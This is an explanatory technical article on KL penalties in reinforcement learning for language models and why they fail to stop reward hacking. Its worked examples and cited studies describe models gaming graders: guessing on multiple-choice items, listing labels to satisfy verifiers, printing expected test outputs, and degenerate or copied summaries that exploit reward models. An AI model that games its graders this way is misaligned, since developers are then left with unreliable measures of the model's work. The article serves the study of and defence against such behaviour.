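# KL penalties toward the initial policy as a safeguard against reward exploitation in reasoning RL

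## What is the KL penalty, and why was it expected to prevent exploits?

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to keep the model close to its initial version. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is used in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the trainer shifts the model toward the responses that scored well. Graders make mistakes, and strong pressure to score well pushes the model toward responses that exploit those mistakes. Developers hoped that a model kept close to its initial version would not change enough to learn these exploits.

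### Training by score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In RL the model goes by the name of policy: given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training starts from an initial policy, often a model that has already learned from example responses, and repeats a short loop. The trainer picks some prompts, samples responses from the policy, sends them to a grader, and changes the weights in the direction

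$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the score and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score on that prompt. The advantage is $R - b$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. The trainer never shows the model how to solve the problem, so all the information about what counts as good comes from the grader.

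There are three kinds of grader. A verifier is a rule-based program. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL penalties from the Mila institute in Quebec and its partners, the verifier extracts the model's boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 if not. Training with a verifier is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reward model, used in RL from human feedback (RLHF), is a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. A judge is a language model that reads the response, sometimes alongside the reference solution, and gives a verdict. Judges are useful where strict matching rejects a correct answer in an unusual form. In *GRPO++*, Wolfe quotes one team that got better models by checking solutions with a judge than with a stricter answer parser.

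Any grader's score is a proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, such as sound reasoning that ends in the right answer, and no program computes it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines reward hacking, or reward exploitation, as optimising a proxy in a way that leads to behaviour that departs from the intended goal. An exploit is a single response that earns a high proxy reward without doing the task.

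If a verifier compares only the model's letter with the reference letter on a four-option multiple-choice question, a blind guess earns full reward one time in four, and training then reinforces guessing. According to Wolfe, practitioners commonly remove such questions for this reason. More elaborate exploits work the same way. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that called for a general rule, such as which trains go east. Models trained with RLVR instead listed each train's label, and a verifier that checked only the labels accepted the list. Models without RLVR training did not do this, though they also differed from the others in other ways.

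When the reward is learned, the flaw is in the reward model itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can earn more reward from such a model by padding its summaries, and the summaries in that project did grow longer.

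### Measuring the distance from the initial policy

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy. The KL divergence from the current policy to it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}\right],$$

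where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the current policy and the reference policy give to the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The two forms agree because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In practice the trainer samples a response from the current policy, runs both models over it, and subtracts the log-probabilities token by token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

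An example with two outcomes shows the scale. Suppose the initial policy produces an exploit with probability 0.01 and an honest response with probability 0.99, and suppose training has brought both to 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.96 - 0.34 = 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy that always produced the exploit would have a KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the reference policy. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. For the same 50–50 policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference policy's responses, is only 0.64 nats.

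Because the KL is summed over tokens, the same total allows a larger average change per token in a short response than in a long one. Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each sampled token roughly 1.5 times as likely, on a geometric average, as it was under the initial policy. Over a 1,000-token chain of reasoning, ten nats is only a 1% change per token.

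### The penalised objective

Training with the penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the second term: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

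The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the objective subtracts per nat of KL divergence. Suppose in the two-outcome example that the grader gives the exploit a reward of 1 and the honest response 0. Moving from 1% to 50% exploits raises the expected reward by 0.49 and adds a penalty of $1.61\beta$, so it improves the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.30. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the initial one, and for any given $\beta$ the best policy has a known closed form. The penalty doesn't strictly rule out any response, because a language model gives every token some positive probability, which keeps the penalty finite.

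Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI brought the penalty into RLHF in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They had rescaled the reward model to unit variance on the initial policy's samples, so at $\beta = 0.1$ each nat of KL reduced the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs from the initial policy. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per step until the KL settled near it. The targets were 10 nats for positive-sentiment continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert traces the idea back to dialogue agents in 2017 and notes that later practice returned to a small fixed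 $\beta$, or to none.

### Clipping is a different constraint

Most RL on language models uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or its descendant Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Both contain a second restraint, which readers of training recipes easily mistake for the KL penalty. It compares the current policy with the old policy, the one that produced the latest batch of samples. For each token, let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ be the ratio of the two probabilities and $A_t$ the advantage. The clipped objective is the average over tokens of

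$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1, raising the token's probability by 10% gives an objective of 1.1, and raising it by 20% gives 1.2. Raising it by 50% still gives 1.2, so there is no incentive to go beyond 20%. With an advantage of −1, the objective stops improving once the probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping limits only improvements, so a change that makes the objective worse counts in full. It also removes the incentive for larger changes without preventing them, which is why *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) calls the constraint heuristic.

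*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also uses the term "KL penalty", but for a penalty on divergence from the old policy rather than the initial policy. The paper presents this penalty, with a coefficient $\beta$, as an alternative to clipping, and it did worse than clipping in the paper's experiments.

The old policy is updated with every batch, so limiting each step does not limit the total change. In the two-outcome example, suppose each response is a single token and clipping holds exactly, so that no probability rises or falls by more than 20% in one step. An exploit whose advantage stays positive then spreads as follows.

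| Steps taken | Probability of the exploit | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the initial policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 55% | 0.017 | 1.86 |
| 32 | 95% | 0.001 | 4.19 |

Each step moves the policy by at most 0.02 nats, yet after 32 steps it exploits almost every time. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would require more steps but lead to the same result. Policies drift in real runs too. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with $\beta = 0$, in which the KL to the reference rises over about a million episodes and then fluctuates while the verifier's reward climbs. He considers that curve healthy, and drift by itself is not a sign of exploitation. Clipping does affect how fast the policy drifts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that PPO's implicit restraint makes the KL from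 the initial policy grow much more slowly.

### Where the term sits in GRPO

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to each question from the old policy and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}\right].$$

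where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $o_i$. Both constraints are visible here. The old policy appears inside the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, the reference policy inside the KL term. The KL term stands within the average over tokens but outside the minimum, so clipping does not touch it and the advantage does not multiply it. PPO as RLHF uses it does this differently: it subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward at each token, and the penalty then reaches the update through the advantage.

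The penalty's position changes what $\beta$ means. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so $\beta$ weighs the penalty against a rescaled reward. With a verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, each passing response has an advantage of 1 if half the group passes and about 8 if only one does. The same $\beta$ (0.04 in that paper) therefore restrains a rare accepted response much less, whether it is a correct solution or an exploit.

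The placement of the penalty also changes how it pulls the policy toward the reference. The gradient of the KL divergence has one part that comes from changes in the log-ratio and another from changes in which responses the policy samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that a penalty in the loss captures only the first part, and that of the four common configurations, only the plain log-ratio in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. For GRPO's estimator, the part captured by the loss, averaged over possible next tokens, equals the gradient of the KL in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. GRPO still pulls the policy toward the reference, but it does not exactly maximise the penalised objective.

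*DeepSeekMath* updated the policy once after each round of sampling. If that means one gradient step, every ratio equals 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect and only the KL term and the small learning rate limit how far the policy moves. An iterative variant in the same work also resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each outer round, when it refreshes the reward model. The penalty then measures distance from the latest reset, so the model can move farther from its initial policy.

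### The original rationale

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on human comparisons of text, and in the simplest version all of that text came from the initial language model. If RL moved the policy far from that model, the reward model would have to score text unlike its training data, and its scores might mean little. One purpose they listed for the KL penalty was to keep the policy within "the range where r is valid", where $r$ is the reward model. The penalty also served as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few responses, and in the style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic.

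Without the penalty, a model rewarded only by a sentiment classifier produced the kind of text they feared, continuing a passage from a novel with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The other remedy they tried was to keep collecting human labels on the current policy's output and retrain the reward model as the policy changed. This mattered for summaries but made little difference for the style tasks.

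Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, kept the penalty for much the same reasons and tested what happens as the policy moves away from the initial one. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using different values of $\beta$, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the initial policy, human preference fell but the reward model's predictions did not, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human judgement. One policy summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of question marks and abuse. Its summaries of unrelated posts used nearly the same template, with "stubbornly",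 "despite" and a closing plea for help. The paper labels this policy KL 250. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the figure implies more than 5 nats per token, with each sampled token on average about 180 times as likely as under the initial policy.

The experiment supports the premise that a learned reward loses its meaning far from its training data, but it does not show that all outputs close to that data are safe. The 2019 work already contained evidence that some are not. Even with the penalty on, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Human labellers preferred the copies even to human-written summaries, possibly because checking for copying is a quick way to check for accuracy. The initial model had sometimes copied too, so RL only had to amplify a habit that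 incurred little penalty. In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the model from optimising the reversed reward, and it produced sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* still trained against a learned reward model, and justified the penalty on its mathematics problems in the standard way, as a guard against over-optimising that model. RLVR then adopted the GRPO formula, although many RLVR recipes, including DAPO, omit the KL term. A judge is also a trained network and may well misread text far from what it has seen, but a string-matching verifier has no training data. It applies the same rule to responses from the initial policy and from a policy 250 nats away, so it accepts a lucky guess from either. With such a verifier, the penalty can help only to the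 extent that the initial policy rarely produces the exploit, because the size of the penalty depends on how improbable a response was under the initial policy, not on whether the response is right.

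## What does the penalty change when a grader accepts some wrong answers?

For any prompt and any fixed β above zero, exactly one probability distribution over responses maximises the penalised objective. It has a short formula, and a perfectly successful training run would produce it. In RLVR, if the verifier gives an exploit and a correct answer the same reward, no choice of β changes how likely the exploit is relative to the correct answer under this distribution.

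### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and write $R(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Since $R(y) = \beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals

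$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}} = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The last step uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} = Z\,\pi^*(y)$. The term $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ scores highest, and any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

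Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. On this reading, a wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same evidence as a right one, so the update leaves their relative odds unchanged. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing collapse onto a few top-scoring texts, which they treat as a separate problem from a misspecified reward. They list exploitable reward models among the limitations that their argument does not resolve.

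The same formula holds for other reference policies. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses a teacher model, and Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the policy that generated the training samples. The proof requires rewards to have an upper limit, because otherwise $Z$ may be infinite. It also optimizes over all possible distributions, but a given neural network may be unable to represent some of them or reach them in training. The values of β below apply to a raw reward between 0 and 1, not to GRPO's rescaled advantages.

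### When the verifier accepts both

Dividing the formula for one response $a$ by the formula for another response $b$ cancels $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to analyse reward hacking in image generators. If the two rewards are equal, the exponent is zero and the odds stay at their initial value for every β. The same is true of the odds between two groups of responses that all get the same reward, such as the correct answers and the exploits that a verifier accepts.

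Suppose on some problem the initial policy gives a correct answer 2% of the time, an exploit 1% of the time, and a response that the verifier rejects the other 97%. With β = 0.2, the multiplier for accepted responses is $e^5 \approx 148$. The three groups then have weights of 2.97, 1.48 and 0.97, which add up to 5.42, so their shares are 55%, 27% and 18%. The shares for other values of β are as follows.

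| β | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | KL from the initial policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 92% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6.2% | 81% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 27% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% | 0.1% | 3.5 |

In every row, one in three accepted responses is an exploit. Raising β from 0.2 to 1 cuts both exploits and correct answers about tenfold. The penalty changes how often the verifier accepts a response, but not the mix of exploits and correct answers it accepts. For this reason, Li, Pandey and Chen's *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) calls RLVR at this optimum a filter.

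An intermediate β is therefore never best. Suppose that each exploit does $k$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and that rejected responses do neither. With two correct answers to every exploit, the net value of the policy is its acceptance rate times $(2-k)/3$. If $k$ is below 2, the smallest β is best because it gives the highest acceptance rate. If $k$ is above 2, it is best not to train on this problem at all. Developers may still have other reasons for wanting an intermediate β, such as keeping the text fluent.

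The penalty also discourages removing the exploit, because a policy that stops exploiting moves away from the initial policy. At β = 0.2, the best policy that never exploits answers correctly 75% of the time, is rejected the other 25%, and scores 0.27 on the penalised objective. The optimum in the table, with 55% correct answers and 27% exploits, scores 0.34. A developer would much prefer the 75% policy, but perfect optimisation of this objective would move away from it.

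The penalty does offer some protection. Without it, every policy whose responses always pass gets the same expected reward of 1, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, a policy that always exploits therefore scores as well as one that always answers correctly. With a small β, the two policies score differently. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the initial policy conditioned on acceptance, which is the always-accepted policy with the smallest KL from the initial policy. Here, this policy gives two correct answers for every exploit. At β = 0.2 it scores 0.30, compared with 0.22 for always answering correctly and 0.08 for always exploiting.

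So the optimum never shifts entirely to exploits or entirely to correct answers. How much this helps depends on the initial mix and on where unpenalised training would have gone, which the formula doesn't determine. If the initial policy exploits a problem ten times as often as it solves it, ten of every eleven accepted responses at the optimum are exploits, whatever the value of β. Always exploiting also scores higher than the initial policy's 0.03, so a run that discovered only the exploit would still improve its penalised objective as it learned to exploit.

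### When the exploit scores higher

Some graders give partial credit. For example, the reward for a programming task might be the fraction of tests that a program passes. If an honest program passes 70% of the tests, and a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs passes all of them, their rewards are 0.7 and 1. These rewards differ by 0.3, so they no longer cancel.

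If the initial odds of an exploit versus an honest answer are again 0.5, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 multiplies them by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, to about 2.2. At β = 1 the factor is only $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, and the odds are about 0.67. A stronger penalty does reduce exploits relative to honest answers in this case, but it can't push the odds below 0.5, because the policy approaches the initial one as β grows.

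If the initial policy produces 2% honest answers, 1% exploits and 97% rejected responses, the optimal policy produces 3.9% honest answers and 2.6% exploits at β = 1, 21% and 48% at β = 0.2, and 9% and 91% at β = 0.1. The honest share peaks at about 22%, near β = 0.185. As β falls, a response becomes more probable only while its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. Honest answers therefore gain share until that average reaches 0.7, their own reward, and then lose share to the exploit. This turning point doesn't exist with an accept/reject verifier, because a correct answer already earns the maximum reward.

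If the grader scores the exploit lower than honest work, a stronger penalty is harmful. With the two rewards swapped, so that the honest answer earns 1 and the exploit 0.7, the odds of an exploit fall from 0.5 to about 0.11 at β = 0.2, but only to 0.37 at β = 1. A grader that partly detects an exploit provides useful information, and a large β makes training use less of it.

A gap can also open under a plain accept/reject verifier on problems that the model can hardly solve, because nearly all of its honest attempts earn 0 and an exploit earns 1. For example, the initial policy might be correct 49% of the time and exploit 1% of the time on an easy problem, but do each 0.5% of the time on a hard one.

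| | Initial policy | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem: correct / exploit | 49% / 1% | 72% / 1.5% | 97% / 2.0% |
| Hard problem: correct / exploit | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.3% / 1.3% | 30% / 30% |
| Average: correct / exploit | 25% / 0.75% | 36% / 1.4% | 64% / 16% |

On each problem, the ratio of exploits to correct answers is the same in all three columns. Averaged over the problems, though, going from β = 0.2 to β = 1 cuts exploits by a factor of 11 and correct answers by less than half. So over a mixed set of problems, the penalty can reduce exploits by more than it reduces correct answers. It does this by lowering the solve rate on the hard problem from 30% to 1.3%, and hard problems are usually the ones that developers most want training to improve.

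In the table, exploits rise from 3% of all accepted responses at the start to 20% at β = 0.2, even though their share of accepted responses to each problem stays the same. Someone monitoring the training run could mistake this rise for the model learning to prefer exploits. Li and colleagues derive the general condition under which the pooled share rises, which is that the problems with low pass rates also have high exploit shares.

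These results assume a fixed reference. If the trainer resets the reference to the current policy, as the iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* does and as He and colleagues do periodically, the multipliers compound. Five rounds at β = 1, each run to its optimum before a reset, multiply every response's weight by $e^{5R}$, as a single round at β = 0.2 would. The odds between equally rewarded responses stay the same however many resets there are, but the five rounds raise the odds of the higher-scoring exploit from 0.5 to 2.2.

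### How much exploitation a KL limit allows

Some recipes, such as the target-KL runs of Ziegler and colleagues, control the KL directly. A KL limit constrains every policy that satisfies it, regardless of the reward or how training found the policy, so it supports a more general guarantee than the formula for the optimal policy.

Let $p$ be the initial policy's total probability of producing an exploit and $q$ the current policy's. The KL divergence splits into a part that depends only on these two numbers and two parts that measure changes within each group:

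$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{exploits}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{others}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{exploits}}$ compares the two policies' distributions over exploits alone, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{others}}$ does the same for everything else. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the same split for the KL in the opposite order, with correct and incorrect responses as the two groups. Neither within-group term can be negative, so a limit of $K$ nats on the total implies

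$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; K.$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the most exploitation the limit allows. The policy that scales up all exploits by one factor and scales down everything else by another always reaches it, because both within-group terms are then zero. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly shows for correct answers that, of all policies that reach a given acceptance rate, the closest to the base model in KL is an exponential reweighting of that model.

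The table gives the highest exploit probability for three initial rates.

| KL limit (nats) | Initially 1 in 100 | Initially 1 in 1,000 | Initially 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 76% |

If the initial policy exploits the grader with probability $p$, a policy that always exploits it has a KL of at least $\ln(1/p)$. This is about 6.9 nats for an exploit that started at one in a thousand. A 10-nat limit would allow a policy to always use any exploit that started above about one in 22,000, yet over a 1,000-token chain of reasoning it amounts to only 0.01 nats per token.

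Making an exploit rarer in the initial policy lowers the bound on its rate only slowly, because the bound depends on the initial rate through a logarithm. With a KL limit of 0.1 nats, reducing the initial rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from 3.7% to 1.2%. Tight limits do hold exploits down, but the same bound applies to correct answers. If the initial policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a limit of 0.1 nats caps the solve rate at 3.7% too.

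Trainers usually average KL over prompts, so the ceiling applies to the average exploit rate. With an average KL of 0.1 nats, a policy could always exploit 1.4% of prompts and match the initial policy exactly on the rest. A low average can therefore hide complete failure on a small class of problems, such as those with wrong reference answers.

Choosing β also sets a loose limit on KL. The initial policy has no penalty, so its score is its acceptance rate. If training never lowers the penalised objective, the final policy's KL can be at most one minus that acceptance rate, divided by β. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this bound for an idealised form of gradient ascent. In the first example, with 3% initially accepted, the limit is 4.85 nats at β = 0.2. Always exploiting requires only 4.6 nats, so the bound does not rule it out, even though the optimum at that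 β has 27% exploits. At β = 1 the limit is 0.97 nats, which caps exploits at about 35%, compared with 2.6% at the optimum. The guarantee from β alone is therefore much weaker than the formula for the optimum suggests, and it is the only guarantee for a run that stops short of the optimum.

### When there is a useful range of β

The odds equation also shows when a developer could pick a β that lets honest work spread while holding an exploit back. Write $h$, $e$ and $r$ for the initial probabilities of honest answers, exploits and rejected responses, and let the exploit outscore honest work by a gap $\Delta$. If $h$ is larger than $e$, the exploit becomes more common than honest answers once β falls below

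$$\frac{\Delta}{\ln(h/e)}.$$

By the same reasoning, honest answers with reward $R_h$ become more likely than rejected responses once β falls below $R_h/\ln(r/h)$. A useful range of β exists if this threshold is higher than the first.

In the partial-credit example, with 2% honest answers and 1% exploits, exploits outnumber honest answers once β falls below 0.43, but honest answers outnumber rejected ones only below 0.18, so honest answers are not the most common response at any β. Suppose instead that the initial policy gives honest answers 20% of the time and exploits once in 10,000 responses, with the same rewards of 0.7 and 1. The thresholds become 0.50 for honest answers and 0.04 for the exploit. The penalty was originally meant for this kind of situation, and it works as developers hoped when β is between the two thresholds. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives 89% honest answers and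 0.2% exploits, while at β = 0.02 it exploits 99.9% of the time.

The penalty works here because the exploit is rare at the start and earns a higher reward than an honest answer. If the grader in this last example gave both a reward of 1, exploits would be one in 2,000 accepted responses at both β = 0.2 and β = 0.02, so a stronger penalty would not lower their share at the optimum. If exploits were as common as honest answers at the start, they would be at least as common at every β.

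Finding the range in practice is harder because it requires estimating $e$ and $\Delta$ for an exploit that nobody may have noticed yet. A rough guess at the initial rate $e$ is enough, because only its logarithm matters. An exploit that started at one in 100 million would lower the threshold from 0.04 only to about 0.02. Doubling the gap $\Delta$, however, doubles the smallest safe β. The gap is at most 1 with a verifier's reward, but many learned reward models have no upper limit on their scores.

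## Why does the penalty fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

The smallest β that prevents an exploit is about the exploit's extra reward divided by $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the initial policy. One β can therefore prevent every exploit only if large rewards become rare fast enough. Suppose that under the initial policy a response earns more than $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$. An exploit that earns $t$ then requires a β above about $t/t = 1$, however large $t$ is. If the probability is $1/t^2$ instead, the exploit requires a β above about $t/(2 \ln t)$, which is about 11 for a reward of 100 and about 540 for a reward of 10,000. This threshold grows without limit as $t$ increases, so no single β prevents every exploit.

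Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into two parts,

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the grader's error. All three vary from one response to the next, so each has a distribution under the initial policy. The upper tail of $U$ is the probability $\Pr(U > t)$ for large $t$. It is heavy if

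$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\, \Pr(U > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A light tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. The normal distribution has light tails, while power laws such as $1/t^2$ have heavy ones. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with 10,000 draws from each kind. The normal draws all fell within a range of 10, but the power-law draws included values around 400.

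A model with a limit on response length can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values.

### High reward at almost no KL

Theorem 1 of the paper is about distributions of rewards and does not involve a language model. For any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean, any target $M$, however high, and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) < \epsilon$.

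The proof constructs $P$. Pick a number $c$ and a threshold $t$, scale up all rewards above $t$ until their total probability is $c/t$, and scale down the rest to make room. The mean rises by at least about $c$, because a probability of $c/t$ now sits on rewards larger than $t$. For large $t$ the KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{\Pr_Q(U > t)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, then for every positive $a$ the logarithm eventually drops below $at$ and the KL below $ac$. The KL therefore goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain in reward remains. If the tail is $e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and the KL stays near $c$ nats.

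The table shows this for $c = 10$. The heavy-tailed reward has $\Pr(U > t) = 1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$, so its mean is 2 and rewards above $t$ average $2t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Initial share above $t$ | New share above $t$ | Rise in mean reward | KL (nats) | KL of the same move with tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 20.0 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
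| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, the same change raises the mean by only about 10, and raising it by that much requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

The ceilings on exploit rates from the previous section still hold. In the last row the policy exploits the grader once in 100,000 responses, and its KL is too small for it to do so often. But the mean reward is the frequency of the exploit times its size, and KL limits only the frequency. To cancel a gain of 20, β would need to be about 1,900 at $t = 10{,}000$ and about 130,000 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Since $c$ can be any number, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalising sum $Z$ is infinite.

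Theorem 2 covers light tails. If $Q$ is light-tailed and the KL from it has a limit, the mean has a limit too, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as the KL does. This follows from the identity behind the optimal policy. No policy's penalised score can exceed $\beta \ln Z$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \le \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$$

for every β at which $Z$ is finite, and a light tail guarantees that such a β exists. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL of $K$ nats can raise the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 0.01 nats that is $0.14\sigma$.

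Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. It applies because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. Suppose we multiply the probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the new and original response distributions is then no larger than the KL divergence between their reward distributions. A policy can produce the new response distribution by setting its next-token probabilities accordingly.

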